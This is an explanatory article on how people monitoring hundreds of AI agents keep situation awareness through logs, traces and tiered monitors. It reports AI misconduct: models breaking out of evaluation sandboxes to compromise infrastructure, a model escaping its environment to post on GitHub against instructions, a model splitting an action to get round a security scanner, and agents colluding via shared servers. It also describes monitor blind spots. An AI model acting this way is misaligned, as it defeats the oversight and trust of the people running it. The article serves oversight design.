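# Real-time situation awareness for people who monitor many AI agents

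## What situation awareness means when the things watched are AI agents

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what will probably happen next. Researchers developed the idea for people who fly aircraft, direct air traffic or run power plants. It now also applies to people who monitor AI agents, because companies run hundreds of agents and one person may be responsible for all of them at once. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command shell, a web browser or another program.

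Take an operator on the evening shift at a software company, with 400 agents running. Some 250 of them repair faults in the company's code, 100 draft replies to customers, and 50 move old billing records into a new database. The operator's screen has a row for each agent, and nearly every row carries a green mark. A manager who walks in could reasonably ask:

- Which agents are getting somewhere, and which have stalled or are going round in circles?
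- What can each of them reach? The customer database? The open internet?
- Has any agent done something in the last ten minutes that its task did not call for?
- Are any of them passing work or messages to one another?
- If nobody steps in, what will have changed by half past nine?

The person monitoring the agents can learn very little of this from the green marks. A green mark may mean only that the program has not crashed, and it may be twenty minutes out of date. There is also too much activity to read it all. If each of the 400 agents acts once every ten seconds, together they produce 2,400 actions a minute.

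A fleet is all the agents that one operator or team is responsible for at the same time. A tool call is an action an agent takes on the outside world, such as running a command or sending a request. A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its actions, their results and, where the company keeps it, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. A trace is a structured log that links the steps of a task across agents and services. If a billing agent hands a damaged record to a second agent for repair, each agent has its own transcript, and the trace links both to the same task. A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads agents' activity and raises alerts, rather than the screen or the person watching it.

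### Endsley's three levels

Most research on situation awareness starts from a definition by Mica Endsley, an American engineer. She had written it by 1988 and based her 1995 theory on it. She defines situation awareness as perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean and projecting their status in the near future. These are the three levels of her model, and each builds on the one before. Critics object that the levels separate processes that happen together in practice.

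*Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) works out the definition of situation awareness for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. Controllers called it "the picture" long before the theory existed.

Perception, Level 1, is knowing the current state of the relevant elements. An air traffic controller perceives the identity, position, altitude, heading and speed of each aircraft in the sector, as well as the weather and pilots' requests. Similarly, a fleet operator knows that agent 212 is running, that its task is to repair a failing test, that it can write to the code repository, and that it made its last tool call four seconds ago.

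At Level 2, comprehension, the operator combines separate facts and understands what they mean for the goals of the job. An air traffic controller notices that an aircraft is not at the altitude she assigned and understands that the difference has brought it too near another aircraft. On the evening shift, thirty agents report failed logins within a minute. To comprehend the situation, the operator has to see not only the thirty faults but also that all thirty agents use the same expired password. Endsley and Rodgers note that a novice controller may perceive everything an experienced one does and still not comprehend the situation, because the novice cannot yet combine the pieces.

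Projection, Level 3, means using that understanding to predict what will happen next, which gives people time to choose what to do. The controller works out that three aircraft will soon break the separation rules if they keep their present headings and altitudes, which airspace will be free for re-routing them, and where the next conflict may arise. The fleet operator might foresee that the agents moving billing records will reach this month's bills in about five minutes, while the agents that write to customers are still quoting from those bills.

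The model separates awareness from decision. A well-trained controller with a wrong picture of the situation can make a bad decision, and an inexperienced one can see exactly what is happening but not know how to respond. Similarly, when a person shuts down the wrong agent, the outcome alone does not show whether they misread the fleet or read it correctly and chose badly. The difference matters because a misreading calls for a better display, while a bad choice calls for better training or procedures.

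Endsley and Rodgers used goal-directed task analysis to identify the information air traffic controllers need. They interviewed eight experienced controllers who were teaching at the academy of the US Federal Aviation Administration. They broke the controllers' goals into subgoals, then identified the decisions each subgoal requires and the information a controller would ideally want for each decision. They left aside whether that information would come by radar, paper strip or radio. The resulting list ranges from call signs and fuel to the projected distance between aircraft. Under comprehension, it also includes the controller's confidence in the displayed data. An operator monitoring AI agents is likewise better off knowing that a green mark is twenty minutes old than assuming it is current.

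The method can be applied to AI agents as well as aircraft. For a fleet of agents, one goal might be to keep every agent within the systems its task requires. To meet that goal, the person monitoring the fleet decides whether to leave an agent running, restrict it or stop it. They need information for that decision, including what the agent can reach, what it has already changed and who relies on its output.

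Two of Endsley and Rodgers's observations about air traffic controllers also apply to fleets of agents. The first is that awareness builds up over time, which is why controllers hand over a sector with a checklist briefing instead of just changing seats. The second is that elements of a situation never become irrelevant, only secondary for a while, and a controller needs some awareness of the secondary ones to notice when they become important again. Endsley and Rodgers cite a near-collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller knew the two airliners might conflict, but he became absorbed in lesser tasks, stopped watching them, and didn't tell the colleague who relieved him. One pilot avoided the collision at the last minute with a manoeuvre that injured twenty-four people. An operator with 400 agents has to treat nearly all of them as secondary nearly all the time.

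### Measuring what an operator knows

Endsley's test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the task at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation just before the freeze. The experimenter then marks each answer right or wrong by checking it against the simulator's record of the true state.

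Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) ran a freeze-and-ask test of this kind in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (this is Tristan Endsley, not Mica). Thirty-one people, seven of whom had flown aircraft, spent 24 minutes on a simulated set of cockpit tasks. They watched dials and lights, took over when an autopilot failed, answered radio calls and kept two fuel tanks at the right level. The experimenters stopped the simulation twelve times, at random intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Each time they asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, six for each of Mica Endsley's levels. Someone who knew nothing would still get about nine right by guessing, so a middling score is weaker evidence of awareness than it seems. The table shows sample questions from their simulator beside invented ones for the evening shift.

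| Level | Cockpit simulator, after Smith and colleagues | Agent fleet (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is this fuel pump switched on? | Is agent 212 running? |
| Comprehension | Is the fuel level in this tank rising? | Do the thirty failed logins have one common cause? |
| Projection | Will this tank fall below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds? | Will the record-moving agents reach this month's bills within five minutes? |

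The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much simpler. Operators rate their own awareness on a set of scales after the exercise, so the ratings don't interrupt it. SART also costs little and can be used outside a simulator.

The two methods can give different results for the same person on the same task, most obviously because people cannot report what they never noticed. An operator who has spent an hour watching 400 green marks may rate herself near the top of every scale, then fail a question about which agents have internet access. Another may feel overwhelmed and still answer nearly everything correctly. People who give their ratings after the task also know how it turned out, and they tend to remember understanding it better if it went well.

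A more basic reason SAGAT and SART can disagree is that they rest on different definitions of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon and colleagues, traces SAGAT to Endsley's three levels and SART to a broader definition that includes the demand a situation places on the operator's attention.

The evidence for SAGAT is stronger. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of fourteen earlier reviews, covers 38 measurement tools and at least 477 primary studies, and it rates SAGAT as the most thoroughly validated tool. Most studies that compared SART with direct questions found no significant correlation between the two, and in some studies SART scores rose with workload. These results are consistent with the suspicion that self-ratings capture how busy or confident people feel. However, the support for SAGAT is not fully independent, because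 all of it in this collection comes from reviews by Endsley, who devised the technique. A critic has also warned that filtering results by statistical significance, as her quantitative synthesis did, can overstate how well the scores predict performance.

SAGAT is also harder to use on a live fleet than in a simulator. If the experimenter blanks the operator's screen for two minutes and lets the agents carry on, the fleet in the example makes 4,800 tool calls that nobody is watching. Pausing the agents as well delays the company's work, and tasks that depend on outside services may fail. Scoring the operator's answers also requires knowing the true state of the fleet, which a simulator contains by construction. In a live fleet, neither the experimenter nor the operator can see an action that left no log entry, so the test can show only whether the operator knows what the records contain.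 A simulated fleet with faults planted in advance avoids both problems, but the results cover only the faults someone thought to plant.

A less disruptive variant is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the experimenter leaves the display on, asks a question while the work continues and times the answer. This suits a job in which nobody could hold 400 agents in memory and knowing where to look is a large part of the skill. *Situation Awareness as a Predictor of Performance* (1999), by Durso and colleagues, compared SART, SAGAT and SPAM on air traffic controllers. In the comparisons that *Measuring Situation Awareness* collects, however, SAGAT was more sensitive than SPAM and predicted performance better.

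Smith and colleagues wanted to measure situation awareness without asking questions. They used sensors to record participants' brain activity, eye movement, heartbeat, breathing and skin response, and tried to predict the test scores from these signals. They report the results as Q², which is roughly the share of variation in scores that a model predicts on data it has not seen. At zero, the model does no better than guessing the average. The models reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. Such sensors might one day warn that an operator has stopped paying attention. Based on these results, they cannot detect whether the operator understands what the agents are doing, which is hard when there are many agents to follow.

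### Neighbouring ideas

Several other terms sit close to situation awareness, and companies sometimes treat having one of them as having the rest.

AI researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, whereas the human-factors term refers to the operator's awareness. A model might know, for example, that it is a language model or that its present task is probably a test. This matters to the operator because an agent that can tell when people are watching may behave differently when they are not. If it does, what the operator saw during testing is a poorer guide to what the agent will do later.

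Explainability means that someone can account for an individual output, such as why an agent deleted a file. If fifty agents each download the same large dataset for a sensible reason and the file server goes down under the load, the operator could get a good explanation for every download and still miss that the server failed because there were fifty of them.

Oversight means having the right and the means to stop an agent, restrict it or undo its work. A person can have both without knowing when to use them, or can see exactly what is going wrong but need a manager's permission to act.

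Situation awareness is most easily confused with observability, because observability is what a company buys when it buys logging software. Observability means that the data exist and people can get at them. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study of air traffic controllers' operational errors that gives a rough measure of how far this is from awareness. In that study, 14 percent of the errors involved misidentifying information on the radar display, and 47 percent involved "inappropriate use of displayed data", which Endsley and Rodgers count as failures of comprehension and projection. Some errors fell into both categories, and those involving inappropriate use tended to be less severe. Still, in nearly half of the errors, the data were on the screen and the controller did not use them properly.

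In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and the research firms METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis. OpenAI had asked the two firms to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

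OpenAI had signs of trouble well before those days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company "missed and failed to act on" several indications that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Missing a sign is a different failure from not acting on it. People who miss a sign lack awareness, even if their logging system recorded it. Those who see it and do nothing may have misjudged what it meant, or may have understood it fully but lacked the authority or the will to stop the work.

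## What operators can see: logs, traces and agent identity

An operator can notice a sign of trouble only if some system records it and somebody can open the record. Perception, the first of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, therefore starts with what the company's systems record and who can read it. Most of what an operator sees of an agent comes from the agent itself or from the software that runs it. That makes it more like a pilot's position report than like primary radar, which detects an aircraft whether or not the pilot reports a position.

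*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on the subject, considers three measures: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. GovAI's shorter account, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, explains that identifiers let outsiders know they are dealing with an agent, monitoring helps the company that runs the agent notice misbehaviour a user might overlook, and logs let people review what an agent did. In practice, identifiers and monitoring rely on logs, because a monitor can read only what some system has logged or passed to it, and an identifier is little use to an operator unless it appears in the log.

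### The agent's own record

The transcript is usually the most detailed source. Each time agent 212 runs its failing test, the transcript records the command, the time and the output, so the operator can see that the agent has run the same command forty times without changing any code in between. A green mark would not show this.

The program around the model normally writes these log entries. The model composes a tool call, and the program carries it out and logs the result. But the model writes progress notes and closing summaries itself. In the 45 real coding sessions that *Soei* (2026) examines, more than half of the to-do items that agents had edited code for and marked complete came with no proof, and about a quarter of the interactions that changed code ended without any verification. A status mark that turns green when an agent reports success therefore shows the operator the agent's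 claim about its work.

*AgentSpy* (2026) points out that even an accurate log of tool calls records nothing smaller than a single action. Suppose an agent runs a helper script, and the script reads a hidden file in the user's home folder, where programs often keep passwords and keys. The log shows that the agent ran the script, but not that the script read the file. *AgentSpy* also argues that the agent's record is evidence "only as far as the agent is cooperative". That seems right for an agent's notes about itself, but too strong for tool calls that the surrounding program logs as it makes them.

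Conventional monitoring also treats a request as healthy if the service returns a success code. *AI agent observability*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Sentry, describes a request that this kind of monitoring would report as a success after 4.2 seconds. The agent made five model calls during the request. On the third, it picked the wrong tool and got outdated information, which the model then summarised accurately.

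It is not obvious what the operator should look at instead. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), nobody has settled on a unit of observation for agents: a single model call is too small, a complete run is expensive, and comparing many runs requires more of them than a live system provides. Failures can also surface late. An agent may use an outdated memory record at step 3 and fail at step 18, so an operator who opens the log at step 18 sees the failure but not its cause.

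By then the log may no longer contain the cause. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines Agentverse, a platform that hosts other people's agents. Developers there have to query the log repeatedly to see new entries, and the log keeps only the most recent ones and can't be searched. *Soei* also found that tools with a limited history dropped the long sessions, which held half the evidence.

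### Traces, and where they break

A transcript stops at the edge of one agent's work, and many tasks do not. A trace joins the pieces. Its basic unit is the span, which is one timed step, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data, has conventions that make each model call, tool call and agent run a span of its own. On the evening shift, when a billing agent hands a damaged record to a repair agent, the trace works like this:

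1. The program that starts the billing job creates a trace identifier and opens the first span.
2. Every step the billing agent takes becomes a new span. It carries the same trace identifier, an identifier of its own and that of the step that led to it.
3. When the billing agent calls the repair agent, its software puts the trace identifier and the current span's identifier into the request.
4. The repair agent's software reads both and attaches them to its own spans.
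5. The logging service sorts all the spans into a tree, and the operator sees one task with two agents in it.

The trace breaks if the software skips step 3 or step 4. The repair agent's work then appears under a new identifier, as a job with no recorded origin. Sentry's *When agents orchestrate agents, who's watching?* recommends that the identifier follow the task through every agent and "not restart at each boundary".

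Broken traces are common, even among people who build monitoring tools. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing trace identifiers with the messages between agents would remove that work. Joining logs by time is a poor substitute, since detecting hand-offs from timing in *Soei* found only about a quarter of the real collaboration.

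Tracing has improved a little since the summer. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its specification of 28 July 2026 fixes the names of the fields that carry trace information. Several software kits already passed this information informally, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). With agreed names, a trace can start in the company's application, follow a tool call to an MCP server and continue into whatever that server calls. But if the server ignores the fields, or belongs to another company that doesn't share its spans, the operator sees only the request going out and the answer coming back.

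Monitoring systems can also miss sub-agents. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that David Rein of METR tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks in March. His findings included a bug that left calls to sub-agents unreviewed. Before the test, the people relying on that system had no reason to think anything was missing. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours.

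Even a complete trace has limits. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that OpenTelemetry's spans do not capture where reasoning came from or how fresh the agent's memory was. Traces also rely on requests to carry an identifier from one agent to the next. If one agent leaves a file and another happens to find it, no request passes between them, so the trace does not link them.

### Host and network logs

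Some records do not depend on the agent or the software around it. When a program on the agent's machine tries to open a file, start another program or make a connection, it makes a system call to the operating system. *AgentSpy* monitors these calls. It would detect the helper script opening the hidden file, whatever the transcript contained.

*AgentSpy* checks whether agents violate prohibitions and whether they meet obligations, but only the first check is much help to an operator while agents run. It checks prohibitions, such as a ban on reading private keys, with fixed rules, and can report a violation from a single system call. Nobody can know whether an agent has met an obligation, such as following the developers' guidance for a task, until the run ends, because the agent might still do so in its next step. Host logs are also limited because each covers only one machine, they pile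 up quickly, and when several agents share a machine it can be hard to tell which agent's program opened a file.

Network logs show which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed. A firewall or a proxy (a server that relays traffic) usually writes them, so they don't depend on the agent's own reporting. If one of the 100 agents that draft replies to customers contacts a server in a country where the company has no business, operators can spot the connection immediately, even if the transcript records only that a script ran. Encryption normally hides what the agent sent.

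The programmer and blogger Simon Willison would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools than on AI monitors. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that a misbehaving model might suspect that another model is monitoring it and try to deceive the monitor, and he says models have already worked together to mislead a checking system. A model can write misleading text for a monitor to read, but that text doesn't change how many bytes went through a firewall. Willison also thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its network closely enough. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, agrees that the problem is familiar and would control agents' access on the same principles as people's.

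Network logs do not show an agent's purpose, however. If a log records that agent 212 sent 40 megabytes to a code-hosting site, the agent may have published the repair it was working on or copied the customer database, and the entry would look the same. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Network logs are good evidence of the first but often poor evidence of the second. People turn to a model's chain of thought or its internal activations to judge purpose. Inc. Russia reports that the head of Embroidery, a company that makes monitoring systems, has called written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble.

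Willison's argument is strongest when an agent has no reason to contact an address, and weakest when it could misuse an address it is allowed to contact. A company can use both kinds of evidence. According to Diario TI, the system that OpenAI described on 29 October has four layers. Three cover the model's activations, its conversation and reasoning, and the wider case. The fourth compares these with network logs, but only for sensitive workloads.

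### Activity in services that agents share

Agents in one fleet usually share some services, such as a code repository, a database or a file folder. On the evening shift, the 250 agents that repair code all save their test reports in one storage folder. The table shows five invented events from two minutes of that evening.

| Time | Agent and task | The agent's own log | The folder's access log |
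|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02:10 | 212, failing login test | Saved a test report | 212 created report 5521 |
| 19:02:48 | 87, slow search page | Opened a test report | 87 opened report 5521 |
| 19:03:15 | 87, slow search page | Saved a test report | 87 created report 5522 |
| 19:03:41 | 130, wrong date format | Opened a test report | 130 opened report 5522 |
| 19:04:02 | 212, failing login test | Opened a test report | 212 opened report 5522 |

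The third column would look normal to an operator, since repair agents save and open test reports all evening and all have permission to use the folder. The fourth column shows that agent 212 left a report that agent 87 opened, and that agent 87 then left one that agent 212 came back for, even though the two agents have unrelated tasks.

Five events could be chance, so the operator needs to know what is normal. Suppose agents across the whole fleet open someone else's fault report about five times an hour on most evenings. Tonight they have done so sixty times in ten minutes, all by the same fourteen agents. These agents are exchanging information, though their tasks give them no obvious reason to.

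The other records would not have shown her this as clearly. No agent called another, so each trace is complete and separate. The network log shows every agent connecting to the storage server, as expected. Each machine's log shows a file being sent or received. The operator could get the same result by matching report numbers across 250 transcripts, if the transcripts keep the numbers and someone thinks to try.

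She now knows which fourteen of the 400 agents to look at, but not whether anything is wrong. All fourteen faults might come from one broken library, in which case the agents are saving the company time by reading each other's notes. Somebody has to open the reports to find out. Diario TI reported in August that OpenAI's agents had shared flaws with one another weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

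A shared service also writes its log independently of the agents that use it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes extending this by having the service that receives a request issue a signed receipt for it. According to the paper, commercial tools collect their data from the agent, the program that runs it or a proxy belonging to the same company. An outsider would have more reason to trust a receipt from the receiving service. The scheme works only with services that agree to issue receipts, and it doesn't cover most of what an agent does on its own machine, which involves no receiving service.

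### Which agent it was, and who approved its task

The folder's log was useful because it identified each agent by number. Many companies let their programs share one account. If all 250 repair agents sign in to the folder as "repair-service", the log shows a single user creating and reopening files, so operators can't see the exchange between agents.

An agent's identifier also has to stay the same over time. If agent 212 restarts at midnight as agent 640, an operator who sees it behave oddly tomorrow cannot tell that it did the same today. Researchers from universities, civil society and industry found no persistent agent identifiers, and no record of which people approved which tasks, in the four most widely used agent frameworks (the software libraries developers use to build and run agents). Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026) reports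 this finding in its summary of an opinion article in MIT Technology Review.

That report deserves some caution because AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and no person reads them before publication. This one also doesn't name the four frameworks or the tests that the researchers ran. The frameworks may lack these features or just leave them switched off, and either way a company can add its own identifiers. Still, other work supports the finding about approvals. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviews 63 public documents about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Tools were clearly present in 40 of them and monitoring or traces in 37. Such documents can show that an agent called a service, but often not who authorised the call, whether a checkpoint came before it or whether anyone independently checked the result. The systems themselves may record more than the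 documents describe. *Auditable Agents* (2026) compares monitoring tools directly and concludes that they leave the question of who was responsible "entirely unaddressed".

Operators use approval records to check whether an agent's work is authorized. Suppose a manager approves a job at 5:00 to move old billing records, and at 8:40 agent 371 starts on this month's bills. If the record shows only that the job was approved, the operator can't tell whether the manager meant to include them, and has to either telephone the manager while the agent carries on or stop work that may be legitimate. A useful record would name the manager, state which months the approval covers, and link it to the agents working under it. It would also include later changes, such as a colleague giving agent 371 wider permissions at 7:00.

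The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, devoted a session of its 127th meeting to tracing delegation to agents and their interactions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what agent identifiers imply for the people agents act for. An identifier that lets a shop recognise an agent from one month to the next will often let it recognise the customer too. This is less of a concern for a fleet of agents working for one company than for personal assistants that browse the web.

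### The cost of full logging, and who holds the data

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) doubt that companies can afford to address blind spots by recording everything their agents do. They give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, they argue, storing and processing the logs becomes impractically expensive. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which Srikumar also co-wrote, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

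How true this is depends on what the company logs. The fleet on the evening shift makes 2,400 tool calls a minute. At 5 kilobytes per entry, a full day at that rate comes to about 17 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. But a model typically receives the task's history again at each step. If the company also keeps a 200-kilobyte input for every call, the total is nearly 700 gigabytes a day, and most of that is repetition. *Soei*'s prototype stores a structured record of coding sessions at about 20 percent of the size of the raw logs, so storage need not be the main obstacle.

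Reading the logs costs more, because at this volume another model has to do it. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers, which check model outputs for violations of the company's rules. These classifiers once added 23 percent to computing costs and now add about 1 percent, because a light check covers all traffic and only what it flags gets the expensive analysis. Checking one output is a narrower job than following an agent through a task of several hours, so the cost of other monitors may be harder to reduce.

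Operators can also save by logging or reviewing only a sample. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies learned to log, for example, one packet in a thousand. That works well for measuring traffic but badly for catching a rare act. Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2 percent sample of part of its internal traffic, and according to Diario TI, the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations fell in that part. At that rate, if a hundred transcripts contained the same problem, the chance of randomly picking at least one of them would be about 18 percent. A company that records everything but reads only a sample can go back to the rest later, which it can't do if it records only a sample.

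Srikumar and Nguyen would therefore concentrate monitoring on the riskier agents. Partnership on AI suggests judging risk by the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily people can reverse them, and what tools and memory the agent has. On these criteria the fifty billing agents come first, since they handle financial data and may overwrite it. The agents that write to customers come next if they send their replies without review, and the repair agents come last if they work in a test environment. This ranking is sensible, but it can give the least attention to the repair agents, and the fourteen agents exchanging reports were all repair agents. Risk tiers are based on what people expect agents to do, while Srikumar and Nguyen say that monitoring exists for the failures nobody can predict. A reasonable compromise is to keep tool calls and the logs of shared services for every agent, but to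 keep full inputs and read the records closely only for the riskier ones.

No single company has all the data, so money alone would not solve everything. The model's supplier may hold its reasoning, a cloud provider may hold the machine's logs, and a software supplier may hold the record of what changed in its service. Srikumar and Nguyen note that these companies do not share this data, and propose a common format for traces that would list the model, tools and data an agent used, with rules on access and retention built in from the start.

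Those rules matter because logs are sensitive. *Soei* found that raw agent logs routinely contain credentials, and its prototype removes the credentials before storing anything. Sentry's tools for AI software record prompts and responses unless the developer turns this off. Anyone given access to the logs may see more of the fleet, but may also see customers' letters and working passwords.

### How many companies monitor their agents

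The most recent figures, reported by Under30CEO, come from the *2026 Observability Forecast for Financial Services* by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. The forecast draws on a worldwide survey of 2,575 people, including 278 IT and engineering professionals in financial services. Of all respondents, 44 percent monitored agentic systems, compared with 38 percent of those in financial services. Respondents expected these shares to reach 77 and 75 percent, respectively, within a year. About 22 percent of the financial firms ran agents with no monitoring.

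The last number matters most because a company without agents has nothing to monitor, so the 44 percent does not mean that the other 56 percent are running agents without monitoring them. *The State of Agent Trust* (Pico, 2026) cites a survey by another vendor, Salt Security, in which 48.9 percent of organisations cannot see traffic between agents. Both vendors sell remedies for the gap they measured, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact percentages.

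A company that answers yes in such a survey may also do very little monitoring. One may have a screen of green marks, while another may check every tool call. Coverage is incomplete even at the companies that build the models. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research found that around 10 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that should have been monitored between May and July may have escaped review. OpenAI now says that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use is visible to its monitors, but it does not publish a percentage.

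## Understanding what the agents are doing

Even with perfect logs, an operator would have far more text than she could read. If each of the evening shift's 2,400 tool calls a minute adds a 5-kilobyte log entry, the fleet produces about two million words a minute, and a fast reader can read only about 300. Comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels, therefore depends on summarizing the logs in an account that is short enough to read and accurate enough to act on.

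For the evening shift, the account might read as follows. Of the 250 repair agents, 190 are making progress, 40 are waiting for the same test server, and 6 keep repeating a command that fails. The other 14 are reading one another's test reports, for no reason apparent from their tasks. The billing agents are on schedule, but agent 371 has started on this month's bills. If the account left out the 14 agents reading test reports, it would mislead the operator even though every sentence in it was true.

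People can also have the right facts and misjudge what they mean. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff who investigated traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were passing messages through a shared software server. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. When the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the messages or see why they mattered.

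### From tool calls to a short account

A tiered system checks all of the activity cheaply and a small part of it thoroughly. For one hour of the evening shift, with invented numbers, it could work like this:

1. The fleet makes 144,000 tool calls. A cheap filter, made of fixed rules and a small model, checks every call and passes on 1,500 that look unusual.
2. A stronger model reads each of the 1,500 together with the agent's task and the steps before and after. It clears most of them and keeps 90.
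3. Another program groups the 90 by likely cause. Thirty are failed logins with the same expired password, so they become one case. The operator receives 11 cases, each with a short summary and links to the log entries behind it.
4. The operator reads the 11 summaries, opens the log entries where something surprises her, and decides what to do.

Later stages can't recover harmful activity that an earlier stage discarded. If the filter catches 95 percent of harmful activity, and the stronger model and the operator each catch 90 percent of the harmful activity that reaches them, the whole system catches only 77 percent. It therefore makes sense to set the filter to let through too many calls rather than too few, since later stages can remove false alarms. To find out what the filter misses, the company can plant known harmful examples in the stream, because a random sample of the rejected calls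 would probably contain no harmful ones.

Operators need the links to the log entries to catch mistakes in a model's summary of the logs. AI analysts make mistakes, as METR's investigators found when they used them on the July incident.

*Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) describes a prototype that divides the work differently and monitors software releases rather than agents. One agent reads a service's code and writes a plan for what to monitor, an ordinary program carries out the plan, and an agent investigates whatever the program flags before passing serious cases to a person. Congdon found that this gave cleaner signals than letting an agent do the whole job in a loop and cost much less to run, but he gives no figures. The design also lets a fleet operator read the plan and see what it leaves out.

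Anthropic's engineers set up chat channels in which each agent, running the company's model Claude, monitors the health of one component of the system that stores their code, according to a company blog post that Congdon quotes. These agents, which the engineers call "superfans", can read logs and performance data and look for anything strange. Anthropic says they find subtle and unfamiliar problems that its ordinary alerts miss. However, the quoted passage gives no rates for false alarms or missed problems, and Anthropic has an interest in reporting good results because it sells Claude.

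The approach would suit the evening shift's shared folder. An agent that watched only the folder would have a good record of how often repair agents open one another's fault reports, so the jump that evening would stand out. But a problem that touched the folder, the database and the mail server might look minor to three watchers that each saw only one of them. The watchers also add to the number of agents with access to sensitive logs, so somebody has to monitor them too.

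An operator may begin to wonder, after the logs already exist, whether repair agents report success without testing their work. With Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, the user describes a behaviour in ordinary words and the tool produces a precise rubric for deciding whether a transcript contains it (Schwettmann, 2025, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*). Here, the rubric might cover whether the agent changed any code, whether it then reported the fault as fixed, and whether it ran the relevant test in between.

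Experts can check the rubric before anyone relies on the results, which is useful because people disagree about how to define many behaviours, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Schwettmann, who presented the tool for Transluce, gives no figures for how often the tool's judgements are right. A rubric also covers only the behaviour it was written to detect, so an operator who never suspected that agents were exchanging reports would not have asked for a rubric to detect it.

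### Judging sequences of actions

The stronger model in the tiered system reads the steps around a tool call because an action that is harmless by itself can be harmful in context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples, both from an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods.

In the first, OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark that instructed participants to post on GitHub, a code-hosting site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment, then posted on GitHub. Coding agents routinely post there, so a monitor that saw only the post, and not the much earlier instruction to use Slack, would have had little reason to object.

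In the other example, a security scanner blocked the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then carried out the same action in pieces that the scanner did not recognise. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner, so someone who read the whole run would have found the purpose.

An agent might open a list of customers, copy it to a temporary folder, compress the copy and send the compressed file to a code-hosting site. Each step looks routine, because the agent's task requires the list, agents constantly copy and compress files, and the site is on the approved list. The operator can tell that customer data has left the company only if a monitoring tool tracks the file through all four steps.

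Judging actions one at a time can also produce false alarms in many harmless runs, even if the check is rarely wrong about a single action. If it wrongly flags one action in a thousand and its errors are independent, about 39 percent of harmless 500-action runs will trigger at least one alert.

Whole runs can be very long, which makes them hard to monitor. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as their runs went on. A monitor built on a similar model could have the same weakness and miss that an action violates an instruction given much earlier.

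OpenAI paused access to the long-running model and built a monitor that reviews each run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that everything they missed was of low severity.

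That result is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no counts, judged the severity itself and notes that the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way in the replay. Its examples of low severity include a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its part of the system, but that timed out before it could run. An operator would probably still want to know that an agent had tried this.

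A monitor that reads whole runs can still miss the fourteen repair agents, because each of their runs looks ordinary. The system has to compare runs to detect the exchange, most naturally when it groups alerts.

### How many alerts are real

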